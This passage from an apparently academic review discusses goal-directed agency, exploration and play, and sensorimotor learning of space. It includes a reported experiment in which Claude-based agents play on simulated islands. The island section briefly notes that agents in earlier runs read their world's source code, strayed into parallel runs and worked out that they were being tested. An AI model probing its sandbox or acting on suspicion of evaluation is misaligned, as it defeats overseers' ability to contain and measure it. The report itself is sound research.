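2. **Execution that compensates for disturbance.** A walker's muscles correct for wind and loose stones, and if the road to the shop is blocked, the walker takes another.
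3. **Meaningful termination.** After success, the agent moves on to something that fits its other goals. After failure, it adjusts its approach, tries a different one or gives up, and giving up affects what it does next.

These requirements cover what the agent would do as well as what it does, so a person walking along an open road on a calm day still meets the second. A washing machine stuck on one programme fails the third because it does the same thing whatever the result.

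Failure matters because goals are nested, with one goal serving another. In one example, a party guest wants ginger ale and can't find a suitable one in the fridge, the pantry or a nearby shop, but finds one at a café. If the café had failed too, the guest would have had to give up on the drink and find another way to meet the goal it served, such as feeling at ease among friends.

### Searching in the wrong place

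Barandiaran and Rama apply their account to a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants. An adult hides a toy at place A while an infant aged 8 to 12 months watches, and the infant finds it. They do this at least three times. Then the adult hides the toy at place B, again in full view. A few seconds later, the infant searches at A.

Infants make this "A-not-B error" more often after more rounds at A or a longer delay, though a very long delay removes it. They don't reliably make it when they only have to look at the right place, and they do better if they stand up for the B rounds. In one experiment, adults moved infants to the other side of the table after the A rounds, which swapped left and right. The infants then succeeded at B, because they kept going to their left.

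These results are hard to explain if the infants don't know where the toy is. Barandiaran and Rama follow the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who argued that the processes behind a successful reach also produce the error. Each search at A strengthens a motor memory that pulls the infant towards A. A short-term memory of seeing the toy pulls the infant towards B, but it weakens during the delay. The infant may look one way and crawl the other. Barandiaran and Rama see the error as this lack of coordination, both between the infant's movements and between a habit and the goal of getting the toy.

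They say that younger babies escape the error because they can't reach either place. But a 2006 study by Melissa Clearfield and colleagues, which they cite on other points, reports that young infants reach correctly. That result fits their theory better than their own explanation does, because an infant who hasn't formed a stable habit of reaching has little tendency to return to A.

The evidence for the second requirement is fairly good. When experimenters moved the box at A while infants were on their way to it, the infants changed course. The third requirement is the most important for the theory, but the evidence for it is weaker. Infants look more at the people around them just after a failed search, which suggests the result surprised them. They usually repeat the error for five to seven rounds and then correct it. But experimenters normally start a new round after a failure, so few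 have recorded what an infant does next. The claim that some infants go straight from A to B rests on what experimenters told Barandiaran and Rama privately. Researchers also tend to exclude infants who give up.

The analysis explains how the infant can be wrong by its own standard and not just the experimenter's, because the infant wants the toy and doesn't get it. But this explanation doesn't depend on the web of habits. We could identify the same error by simply assuming that the infant wants the toy, so the case illustrates the requirements without testing the claim that norms come from self-maintenance.

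### Selection or self-maintenance?

The selected-effect view, a rival theory that the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander helped develop, traces norms to evolution. It holds that the function of a trait is whatever it did in the past that led natural selection to favour it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but selection favoured them for the pumping, so a heart is malfunctioning if it pumps badly but not if it is just quiet. On the self-maintenance view, by contrast, the heart's function is to pump because the rest of the body depends on it now.

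The two views agree about hearts but disagree about traits with no history of selection. Suppose a mutation gives a single bacterium a pump that removes a poison that would otherwise kill it. The next day the pump jams. On the self-maintenance view, the pump has malfunctioned, because the rest of the cell depended on it. On the selected-effect view, it has stopped doing something useful but hasn't malfunctioned, because selection hadn't yet had time to give it a function.

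The first verdict sounds more natural. A selectionist can answer that malfunctioning means falling short of what things of that type are supposed to do, and that this pump is the first of its type. Barandiaran and Rama reply that the dependence among the parts supplies a standard without a type. New habits raise the same disagreement, although some selectionists would say that a kind of selection also happens within a lifetime, as connections in the brain compete.

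### Who chose survival?

A sceptic can accept that a cell dies below a certain temperature and still ask why dying counts as failing. The cell's chemistry also determines when it will burst, but that doesn't mean it ought to burst. Virgo and colleagues mentioned survival as one possible good set among others. Even Maturana and Varela originally denied that living systems have purposes, and said that purpose belongs to the observer's description. Varela changed his mind in a 2002 paper with Andreas Weber.

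The enactive reply draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote. Unlike a stone, an organism has to do certain things to continue existing. It can also fail to recover from a disturbance, whereas planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. On this view, the organism's way of existing sets the standard, and an observer only discovers it.

This reply shows that survival isn't arbitrary in the way a tenant's preference is. It is less successful at showing that a cell ought to do what it must do to continue. A flame must draw in oxygen to continue, but few people think it ought to. Enactivists can answer that a flame lacks adaptivity, but adaptivity is another fact about how the cell behaves, and the sceptic can accept it without accepting any "ought".

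An observer also has to choose which system to judge. As a human hand forms in the womb, cells between the fingers destroy themselves, which allows the fingers to separate. Each of these cells fails if the standard is survival, even though it does its job as part of the body. Both the cell and the body maintain themselves, so an observer can't use self-maintenance alone to decide which of the two to judge.

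### Lives that don't serve survival

People climb dangerous mountains and go on hunger strike. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. If survival were the only standard, all of this would count as failure.

Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms unrelated to biological needs, as long as they belong to some other self-sustaining form of life, such as a psychological or cultural one. A web of habits is one example. A climber who stops after an injury may be safer, but she loses the training, friendships and plans that made up much of her life. Climbing can therefore maintain her identity even though it endangers her body.

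The reply works less well for someone who deliberately changes identity. A monk who leaves his monastery to marry ends a whole web of habits, and he may be right to do so. Enactivists could say that a larger identity survives the change. But if they can find a larger identity whenever they need one, no behaviour could count against the theory.

Salmon are an even harder case for the self-maintenance view, because spawning kills them and so ends their habits too. The selected-effect view can count spawning as a success, because earlier salmon that spawned left descendants. Some defenders of self-maintenance say that the self-maintaining system spans several generations. Spawning then counts as a success, but only because they are judging that system instead of the individual fish.

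### Machines with nothing at stake

If norms come from self-maintenance, a machine that loses nothing by failing has no norms of its own. Barandiaran and Rama describe a robot that stops when it finishes a task. It may have just reached the end of its instructions, in which case the success matters only to whoever is watching. If it fails and only records "failed", the failure doesn't matter to it either. Barandiaran and Rama accept that people can direct machines towards goals, but deny that such machines have purposes.

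Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, draw a similar conclusion after asking whether each kind of AI system can evaluate its own behaviour and where its criteria come from.

| Kind of system | Can it evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the criteria come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that learn from labelled examples | No | People's labels |
| Planning programs | Only by checking whether a set condition holds | Goals that people specify in advance |
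| Control systems | Yes, by their present distance from a target | A target that people choose |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, including delayed effects | A reward function that people choose |
| Programs that reward themselves for learning or find their own goals | Yes | Partly the program's own experience |

Rafiee and Sutton conclude that even the last group lacks norms that arise from its own organisation. They also put large language models in the first group, a classification that fits models trained only to predict text. Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. In this paper, he and Rafiee argue that reinforcement learning falls short of the enactive ideal partly because the reward comes from outside the agent.

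None of this rules out a machine with norms of its own. Barandiaran and colleagues say their definition isn't restricted to living organisms. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that being alive isn't one of the three conditions, and uses the enactive approach to argue that groups, and people combined with machines, can be autonomous agents. Rafiee and Sutton leave open what a machine would have to maintain, but suggest its battery, hardware or learned skills.

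A battery is a poor candidate, because a robot with a flat battery can start again once somebody charges it. Learned skills are closer to what Barandiaran and Rama have in mind. In Der and Martius's humanoid, connections fade unless movement renews them, so the robot's crawling helps preserve the connections that produce it. The crawling is a rudimentary habit by the comparison with a riverbed, and it arose without the robot having any quantity to optimise. But the robot has no network of other habits that would weaken if the crawling stopped.

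## Is exploration or play action without a goal?

Der and Martius's humanoid went through many movements without aiming at any of them. People seem to do something similar when they wander around an unfamiliar town or press the buttons on a new gadget to see what happens. Psychologists call this exploration, and contrast it with exploitation, which means using a known method to pursue a particular goal. Some treat exploration as acting without a goal. Gozli and Dolcini (2018) argue in *Reaching Into the Unknown* that an explorer still has goals, just not a specific distant one.

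### Near and distant goals

A single action often has several intended outcomes. Someone who flips a switch also turns on a lamp, brightens the room and makes it easier to go on reading. Gozli and Dolcini arrange such outcomes in a hierarchy, from low-level goals, such as completing a finger movement, to high-level goals, which are further away in space or time. More simply, these are near and distant goals. The difference is relative, since turning on the lamp is distant compared with moving a finger but near compared with enjoying a book.

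Gozli and Dolcini's main example is going home from work. A woman walking home has the distant goal of arriving there and near goals such as crossing this road and turning at that corner. One evening she tries a street she doesn't know. She still means to cross the road and reach the next corner, and tripping would still be a failure, but she isn't hoping to find anything specific. Gozli and Dolcini say that she may have a vague distant goal, such as coming across something interesting. If she happens to pass an art gallery, it can be her reason for taking that street next week.

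The same thing happens on a smaller scale when someone presses an unmarked button and a light comes on. She can say that she turned on the light, but she couldn't have meant to, because she didn't know what the button did. After a few more presses, she can turn the light on deliberately. Gozli and Dolcini conclude that exploitation depends on earlier exploration, since people have to find out what their movements do before they can use them. This is the most valuable part of their argument because it helps explain where goals come from. Weinbaum and Veitas complained that definitions of intelligence leave this out.

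### Loosening a goal's hold

Gozli and Dolcini contrast their account with psychologist Bernhard Hommel's model. In the simplest version of the model, a person chooses between two movements. The goal strengthens the movement that serves it, and each movement inhibits the other. The person shifts towards exploration when the goal's influence and the inhibition between the movements both weaken.

A simplified version, with invented equations and numbers, shows the effect. Suppose the walker can turn left for home or right towards some music. The strengths of the two tendencies are

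$$L = 1 + g - wR, \qquad R = 1 + m - wL,$$

where $g$ is the support that the goal of getting home gives to the left turn, $m$ is the pull of the music, and $w$ is how strongly each tendency inhibits the other. She follows the stronger one.

| State of the walker | No music ($m = 0$) | Music ($m = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Set on getting home ($g = 1$, $w = 0.5$) | Left 2.00, right 0.00 | Left 1.67, right 0.67 |
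| Exploring ($g = 0.2$, $w = 0.1$) | Left 1.11, right 0.89 | Left 1.06, right 1.39 |

Music that can't distract her when she is set on getting home is enough to turn her right when she is exploring.

Gozli and Dolcini accept that exploring weakens the link between distant goals and particular movements. They object that Hommel's model calls only the distant outcome a "goal", so a person seems to have no goal when that outcome's influence fades. In their revision, the two turns are also goals. They also argue that having a distant goal consists partly in which movements compete, and that the goal isn't a separate force pushing on the movements below it. If the walker wants the fastest way home, stopping at the gallery competes with going home, but if she wants a pleasant evening, it doesn't. By exploring, she can discover that one trip allows for both.

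The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because the distant goal in Hommel's model loses influence but doesn't necessarily disappear, and both accounts could predict the same route through the streets. They differ on whether a turn that serves no particular destination should count as a goal.

### A dot with nowhere to go

Gozli and Dolcini apply their account to experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing or controlling something. In *The influence of goals on sense of control* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 20 students steered a dot as it moved across a screen for ten seconds at a time. A key press turned the dot 20 degrees left or right, but in some trials only 20%, 50% or 80% of presses worked. Afterwards the students rated, from 0 to 100%, how much the dot had responded to them.

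The task had three versions. In one, the students steered the dot into a small square as often as they could. In another, they kept it near a cross in the middle of the screen, with no clear point of success. In the third, they pressed the keys as they liked. The students felt less control with the square than with no target, even though the dot responded to the keys equally well and the instructions were to ignore performance. Ratings with the cross did not differ reliably from ratings with no target.

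A second experiment repeated the main result. In *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2016), 18 students steered a similar dot while remembering a string of digits. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated their control at 5.68 on average without a target and 5.38 with one. The effect is small. By comparison, lengthening the delay between key press and turn from 0.1 to 0.7 seconds lowered the average rating from 6.91 to 3.97.

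These results could mean that people don't need a goal to feel in control, and that a goal can even reduce that feeling. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop to disappointment. When people see a square, they expect to hit it, and missing makes them feel less in control even if the dot turned exactly when they told it to. Other experiments also suggest that success affects the feeling of control. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), people steering towards a square felt more agency when the computer improved their performance by ignoring their mistaken key presses. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) made success depend on whether the target happened to be white or blue when the dot arrived. People felt more in control after a success, even though the steering was almost identical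 either way.

On Gozli and Dolcini's reading, removing the square took away a distant goal but left the near goal of steering the dot. Wen and colleagues nearly agree, writing that people without a target "probably acted upon internal goals". *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) also favours this reading. In its experiments, people aimed at areas of a screen and the researchers altered what they saw. People's feeling of agency depended on whether the feedback matched their goal, not on whether they had made a suitable movement. If that holds generally, people who feel agency over a dot with no target must have some goal that the dot's movement matches, such as making it turn left now. But everyone in those experiments had a target, so applying the result to steering without one is a guess.

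The effect of a target may also be limited to tasks like this one. *Goal-Directed Movement Enhances Body Representation Updating*, a 2016 study, found that people's average rating of agency over a virtual hand was nearly the same whether they moved it with a goal (2.59) or without one (2.60).

The two experiments don't cleanly test either reading, because the students without a target still had a task. In both experiments, they were told to find out whether the dot responded to their key presses. That question has a right answer, so someone who never pressed a key would have done badly. The experiments therefore compare students trying to hit a target with students trying to find something out.

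### When is a movement a goal?

Gozli and Dolcini say that exploration without goals would hardly count as genuine action. This claim could easily become true by definition. If every movement that a person controls has its own completion as a goal, then no controlled movement could be a counterexample, and any movement that lacked a goal, such as a twitch, would not count as action.

Gozli and Dolcini's claim is more informative if a near goal has to make some difference to the movement. Suppose somebody bumps the walker as she reaches for a door handle. If her hand corrects its course, the movement was directed at the handle. Barandiaran and Rama similarly require goal-directed behaviour to compensate for disturbances. By this test, much human exploration has near goals. Der and Martius's humanoid robot is a less clear case. It can also settle back into a pattern of movement, but its learning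 rule contains no posture or place for it to reach. Gozli and Dolcini could reply that the robot isn't really acting, but that would settle the case by definition.

Near goals also provide no standard for judging much of what an explorer does. The walker failed at a near goal when she tripped, but no near goal made turning left better than turning right. Sutton wants a goal because it makes one action better than another, and the goal of completing a movement can only make one way of completing that movement better than another.

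### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, published in October 2026, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues recorded what a capable machine did without an assigned task. They gave a virtual body to Claude Code, a coding assistant that can run commands and edit files, using Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7. They called the combination Eko and put 13 copies on separate, identical simulated islands for 30 hours each.

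The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and platforms of various heights, including a Peak and a taller Spire. Eko can move to a position, jump, stop, pick something up, place it or throw it. It receives only a text listing the position, size, shape and colour of everything on the island. No instruction mentions that new cubes appear if the rock hits something with enough force.

Each session began with the message "Begin". Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to continue with whatever it wanted to do. Every hour the experimenters restored the island and cleared the agent's running record of events, but they kept its files, which included a log of what had happened and a file of knowledge and techniques. The agent could also write notes and programs for itself. No prompt specified an activity, and the agent received no reward or score.

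The experimenters also sealed each agent off from everything except its island. In earlier runs without this precaution, some agents read the source code of their world or wandered into parallel runs. Some worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were in an experiment and began taking notes on what it was testing.

The 13 agents started identically but went on to do very different things. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the quickest in hour 2 and the slowest in hour 30. Four built a column of at least ten blocks. Agent 9 spelled its name in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop, and bowled the rock at a triangle of cubes. Agent 12 never climbed a platform and spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures, including a butterfly, a sailboat and a Christmas tree. Some agents also did nothing for a while, replying with a single full stop each time they were asked to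 continue.

Several ran experiments. Agent 1 had measured how high a block went when thrown straight up from the ground, and its peak was 19.55 units. It predicted about 26 for a throw made during a jump, but the block reached 32.24. The agent proposed that a thrown block inherits some of the thrower's upward speed, and worked out that a throw made while falling should then do worse than one made standing still. It tried this, and the block reached only 16.27. The simulator's code confirms the idea:

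$$\vec v_{\text{object}} = s\,\hat d + 6\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}}.$$

Here $s$ is the throwing speed (at most 10), $\hat d$ is the chosen direction, $\hat y$ points straight up, and $\vec v_{\text{body}}$ is the thrower's velocity. Six of the 13 agents discovered the effect. Cloos and colleagues hadn't known about it, because another AI model had added the last term while writing the code for the island.

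Agent 1 already had the goal of throwing a block as high as possible, but a false prediction exposed its mistake. The block went higher than its theory predicted, so the result contradicted the theory even though it served the goal.

### Four signatures of play

Play can have a goal even when it has no outside purpose. A child who tries to walk home without stepping on a crack has a goal and can fail at it, although nothing beyond the game depends on the result. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game partly as voluntarily accepting unnecessary obstacles. Cloos and colleagues take four signatures of play from Suits and several other writers, and they find all four on the island.

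The first is making up rules, as when Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and then tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. The second is returning to an activity in a new form, as when Agent 12 drew a figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list each time for a shape it hadn't made.

The third signature is make-believe. Agent 10 laid out twelve blocks as a clock face and, at four in the afternoon, stood where the hour hand should be. Agent 9 accidentally threw the ring into the sea, then built a stone heart in its memory.

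The fourth is doing something for its own sake, with goals that one is willing to change or drop. The main example is agent 10's attempt to juggle two blocks. After recording ten successful cycles and building a monument to them, the agent reported 50 cycles in 2.4 seconds. It noticed that this was impossible, since a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. Its program had been catching the blocks just after releasing them. The agent cancelled the record, failed once with a stricter procedure, and then managed ten genuine cycles in 30.7 seconds. This may well be play, but it is poor evidence that the agent was only weakly committed to its goal, because it made its own success criterion stricter when it found that it had been passing too easily.

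A language model read the records of 23 runs and listed 682 episodes with at least one signature, 495 of them from the 13 Claude agents. Its instructions gave setting oneself a new goal as an example of the first signature, and changing or abandoning such a goal as an example of the fourth. So the list can't show that the agents acted without goals, because having a goal could qualify an episode for inclusion.

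Five agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 75 of the other episodes, and five built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 produced the remaining 112. That is about 15 and 22 episodes per agent, compared with 38 for Claude. Both groups had a much narrower range of activities. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and no Kimi agent recorded making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or tidying their files.

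The researchers also ran 13 agents on each of two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, for ten hours. A language model rated these agents' episodes and those from the Opus 4.7 agents' first ten hours, without being told which model was which. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku on every signature. These scores are totals across all of an agent's episodes, so an agent that does more things can score higher without being more playful in any one of them.

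### Goals that came later

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the 13 Claude agents four tasks they had never mentioned before, and compared these agents with 13 new ones that had the same model and tools but empty memory files. Each agent had one hour per task on a fresh island.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | With no experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
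| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | Similar overall, but two agents managed only 4 blocks | Similar overall; every agent built higher than 4 |

The model's settings never changed, so anything the agents had learned had to be in their files. To check this, the experimenters deleted every mention of one idea from each of three agents' files and repeated each task five times with and without the deletion.

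After Agent 2 lost its notes on making cubes with the rock, its average fell from six towers to two, the most the original twelve cubes allow. Its other scores stayed the same. After Agent 1 lost its notes on throwing during a jump, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the other task, apparently because it went back to the more reliable method of carrying and placing them.

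Agent 7 built taller columns after losing a note in which it had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing worked better. Agent 12 made a similar mistake when it recorded as "verified" that jumping lifts the body by only about 0.02 units, and it advised itself not to waste time on climbing. It never got onto a platform, either in its 30 hours or in the later tasks. When an agent chooses its own activities, an error like this can persist, because an agent that has given up climbing is unlikely to find out that it can climb.

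The deletions are good evidence that specific notes caused specific successes and failures. But they come from repeat tests on three chosen agents, so they don't show how often such notes matter. The comparison with new agents shows that experience without an assigned task can help later. No agent spent the 30 hours practising a task, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of experience helps more.

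Having a goal didn't rule out exploration either. One of the inexperienced agents built two five-block towers, said that twelve cubes weren't enough for another, and began trying things it hadn't done yet. After carrying the rock down from a platform, it noticed a new cube. It threw the rock to see whether impacts made more cubes, and ended up with five towers.

### Without goals, or with goals of their own?

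The standard prompt described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring, which is close to the vague distant goal that Gozli and Dolcini attribute to the walker on a new street. To test whether this mattered, the researchers ran five more Claude agents for 30 hours with that description removed and the other instructions cut down. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so curiosity doesn't seem to depend on that text, though five runs could miss a moderate effect. The list of 682 episodes of play doesn't include these agents.

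The agents still received an automatic message to go on doing whatever they wanted. The template for their knowledge file still included instructions to mark which claims were hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute them. These instructions nudge an agent towards doing experiments, even if nobody has told it what to test.

The ratings also warrant caution. The language model that listed the episodes had to find an observable action for each one, but it interpreted those actions partly from what the agents wrote. In one episode, agent 1 threw a cube onto the Spire, began calling it a monument, and later set off across the island to visit it. The agent got stuck 14 units away and wrote that this was close enough. Without the agent's words, an observer would see only a cube on a pillar and an unfinished walk. Fluent descriptions could make ordinary movements look more like make-believe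 than they are.

The most important limit is that, before it reached the island, Claude Opus 4.7 had learned from a vast amount of human writing, which is full of people's purposes, and had been trained to carry out tasks. Basketball, bowling and Christmas trees obviously come from people. Cloos and colleagues reply that replaying memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the island was new and the agents learned facts about it that helped them later. That argument is convincing about the facts but less convincing about the aims, because an agent had to discover how to get up the Spire, but the idea that a tall thing is worth climbing is common in human writing.

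The experiment therefore doesn't show learning by a system that never had goals. On the island, the agents had no assigned task but set goals of their own. In its first hour, agent 1 chose to climb the Spire and missed the top by 3.3 units. It tried standing on a carried block, throwing blocks up and stacking them. It left to do other things, then came back with new methods until it succeeded in hour 5. This fits Barandiaran and Rama's requirements fairly well, since the goal shaped the behaviour from the start, the agent worked around obstacles, and failure changed what it did next. It doesn't show that the agent had anything at stake, and Cloos and colleagues leave open whether the agent experienced enjoyment.

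The island did have success conditions for near goals. After each attempt to pick up or place an object, the simulator reported whether the attempt had worked and gave a reason if it had failed, such as the object being out of reach. The agents had to decide the rest, such as whether a cube belonged in a tower or the wing of a butterfly.

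## What can a machine learn from acting and sensing with no task?

The agents on the island started with human aims. Some robotics researchers have studied a machine that starts without even knowing that it has a body or is in space. They build on an idea that the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë published in 2001. On this view, perceiving means mastering sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensations change with movement. Laflaquière and Hemion (2016), in *Grounding object perception in a naive agent's sensorimotor experience*, give the example of a bottle. An agent that sees the cap can predict that moving its eye in a certain direction will bring the label into view.

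This idea doesn't require the agent to want the bottle. If the idea is right, a machine could learn to perceive by moving and observing how its sensations change, even if no sensation is better than another.

### Changes that movement can undo

Space is a good test case because a camera's output doesn't include the camera's position. *Discovering space* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2018) describes a "naive" agent that receives numbers from its sensors and sends numbers to its motors without knowing what any of them mean. To discover space, the agent needs to be able to tell an object that moves from one that changes colour.

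Their solution comes from the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote about the problem in the 1890s. If an object moves a metre away, an observer can recover the earlier view by moving a metre towards it. If the object changes colour, no ordinary movement brings the old colour back. Changes of position are therefore the ones an agent can cancel by moving, whatever the object is.

### Predicting the next sensation

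In *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2018), Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz asked whether an agent would pick up the structure of space just by learning to predict. They repeated the experiments in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019), using a more realistic simulation and 50 runs per condition instead of 10.

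In the 2019 version, the agent has a fixed base and a sensor that its motors can move. Its motor state $m$ is a list of numbers describing its posture, and its sensory state $s$ is a list of numbers from the sensor. An unknown function links them,

$$s = \phi_\varepsilon(m),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the state of the environment. The agent has access to $m$ and $s$, but not to $\phi$, $\varepsilon$ or the sensor's position $p$.

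The agent's neural network has two parts. An encoder turns a motor state into a code $h$, usually made of three numbers. A predictor takes the code for the present posture, the code for the next posture and the present sensation, and outputs a guess $\tilde{s}_{t+1}$ at the next sensation. The same encoder handles both postures. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average squared error over $K$ transitions,

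$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\tilde{s}^{(k)}_{t+1} - s^{(k)}_{t+1}\right|^2.$$

The loss does not include positions or specify how the codes should be arranged. Only the experimenters know $p$, and they use it afterwards to check whether the codes resemble it.

One agent explores a 10 by 10 grid that wraps around at the edges. Each square produces four numbers, which vary smoothly from square to square. The sensor can reach a block of 5 by 5 squares. One of the agent's three motors does nothing, so many postures put the sensor in the same place. The other two move the sensor unevenly. To reach five consecutive squares, a motor has to take the values 0, 0.016, 0.125, 0.42 and 1. The last step needs a motor change 37 times as large as the first, so the agent can't read distances directly from its motor values.

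The other agent is a three-segment arm in a room containing 16 objects. A camera at the tip supplies 768 numbers, three for each of its 16 by 16 pixels. The camera moves in a horizontal plane and always faces the same way.

Both agents choose postures at random and collect 150,000 transitions. The three conditions differ only in whether and when the environment moves. It moves during each transition, between the present sensation and the next one, or after each transition, or never. Moving the whole environment has the same effect on the agent's sensations as moving the agent's base the other way.

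### How closely does the code match space?

Two scores compare the codes with the true positions. The first concerns topology, meaning which points are close to which, regardless of exact distances:

$$D_{\text{topo}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{|h_i-h_j|}{\max_{k,l}|h_k-h_l|}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{-50\,|p_i-p_j|}{\max_{k,l}|p_k-p_l|}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of postures tested. The exponential is close to zero unless two positions are near each other, so the score is high when postures that put the sensor in nearly the same place have very different codes. On the grid, even neighbouring squares get a weight of only about 0.00014, so the score depends almost entirely on whether postures that reach the same square share a code. Neighbouring squares still end up side by side in plots of the codes.

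The second score concerns distances. The experimenters first find the stretching, turning, slanting and shifting that best fits the codes onto the true positions, and call the result $h^{(p)}$. Then they compute

$$D_{\text{metric}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\big|\,|h^{(p)}_i-h^{(p)}_j| - |p_i-p_j|\,\big|}{\max_{k,l}|p_k-p_l|}.$$

A score of zero means equal steps in space correspond to equal steps in the code. Because the fit allows slanting, the code can score zero without preserving right angles.

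| When the environment moves | Prediction | Topology | Distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| During each transition | Poor | Arbitrary on the grid, rough for the arm | Arbitrary on the grid, poor for the arm |
| Never | Good | Captured on the grid, sometimes distorted for the arm | Partly captured |
| After each transition | Good | Captured | Captured |

When the grid moves during every transition, the present sensation can't be used to predict the next one. The network's best prediction is the average sensation, whatever the posture, so sorting postures by where they put the sensor does not improve its predictions, and its codes have no recognisable spatial arrangement.

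The arm does slightly better in the same condition because its room has walls. When the arm reaches to the left, the camera never gets to the far right of the room, so each posture has a slightly different average view. These averages change smoothly with position and reveal a rough layout. In the 2018 experiments, which used a flat room and ten distance sensors, no spatial structure emerged in this condition, even for the arm.

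Walls help when the room moves too often, but if the room never moves, the arm's network may give two distant places the same code because they look alike. Moving the room between transitions solves this, because places that look alike with the room in one position usually look different with it in another.

The pattern persisted through several changes to the set-up. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz used a code of 25 numbers instead of 3, and built agents with six motors. They also mention unpublished runs in which the spatial structure appeared even though the predictions were very inaccurate.

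### Why would space help a predictor?

Suppose two postures, $a$ and $b$, have always produced the same sensation as each other. If a network gives them the same code, then once it learns what sensation $a$ produces in a new room, it can predict the same for $b$ without trying $b$.

Distances help in a similar way. On the grid, changing a motor from 0 to 0.016 moves the sensor one square, and so does changing it from 0.42 to 1. Suppose the first change takes the sensor from a red square to a blue one. If the grid then shifts by three squares, the second change takes it from red to blue. An agent that has learned to treat the two changes alike can use this on a grid it has never seen. If the first change takes the sensor from a green square to a yellow one, the agent can predict that the second will too whenever it starts from the same green square.

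A short derivation shows why this always works. Write $g(p,\varepsilon)$ for the sensation at position $p$. Shifting the environment by $\delta$ is equivalent to shifting the sensor by $-\delta$, so

$$g(p,\ \varepsilon+\delta) = g(p-\delta,\ \varepsilon).$$

Suppose the agent gets one sensation at $p_i$ before the shift and the same sensation at $p_{i'}$ afterwards. If no two places produce the same sensation, then $p_i = p_{i'} - \delta$. If another sensation matches in the same way at $p_j$ and $p_{j'}$, then $p_j = p_{j'} - \delta$. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the shift and leaves

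$$p_j - p_i = p_{j'} - p_{i'}.$$

The two movements cover the same distance in the same direction, even if the motors move differently for each. An agent can't make this comparison if its environment never moves.

The experiments don't directly show that the structure improved prediction, because Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz didn't test how well the networks generalised. In the room that never moved, the network predicted well without learning distances, so accurate prediction doesn't always require them. In principle, the predictor could also compensate for a badly arranged code. The researchers leave open exactly why training arranges the codes spatially.

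### The standard inside the loss

This agent had no task, but it did have a success criterion, because training changed the network to reduce its prediction error. Laflaquière and Hemion wrote that naive agents "can't be complete tabula rasa", because some drive has to make them engage with the world and process what they sense. In their own work, random movement makes the agents engage with the world, and a drive to predict makes them process what they sense. The 2018 paper also describes learning to predict as the only driving force in its agents.

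One can reply that minimizing prediction error doesn't require the agent to reach any particular state of the world. A bright room is no better than a dark one if the agent can predict both. The results support this reply, because the loss can't explain by itself what the agent learned. All three conditions used the same loss, but on the grid only two produced spatial codes. The difference came from when the environment moved.

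The network used its prediction errors only to correct its predictions, and its movements were random. An agent that chose its movements to reduce its errors could succeed by keeping still, and it would then prefer some situations to others. Random movement rules this out, but it also means that the network had no influence over which movements it learned from. It needed only a record of movements and their results, so a second network trained on the same record would learn just as well without moving anything.

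Laflaquière and Hemion's program for finding objects doesn't even compute a loss. It lives in a row of 150 squares, each with a value from 1 to 10, and an object is a block of 40 squares whose values stay together when the block moves. The agent senses three squares at a time. It records what it senses, how it moves and what it senses next. At first it can't separate the object from its surroundings, because every transition in an unchanging scene is reliable. After the object moves, the agent looks for sensations it already knows, repeats the movements it remembers and checks whether the same results follow. For each remembered transition, it calculates

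$$P = \frac{\text{number of scenes in which the transition held}}{\text{number of scenes explored}}.$$

After 350 changes of position, a group of seven sensations stood out. The agent could still move reliably from any of the seven to any other, and together they corresponded to the object. The experimenters used a separate clustering method to display the group, but they say the agent needs only the probabilities.

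Counting how often something happened isn't a search for a better score, though an observer could describe it as one. For example, if a transition held in seven scenes out of ten, 0.7 is the estimate with the smallest average squared error. Shoji and colleagues' redescription of learning rules lets an observer do the same more generally. The program's makers also meant it to serve a drive for prediction, so it comes close to the strictest grade of objective-free learning but doesn't clearly meet it.

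### Agents that like what they do

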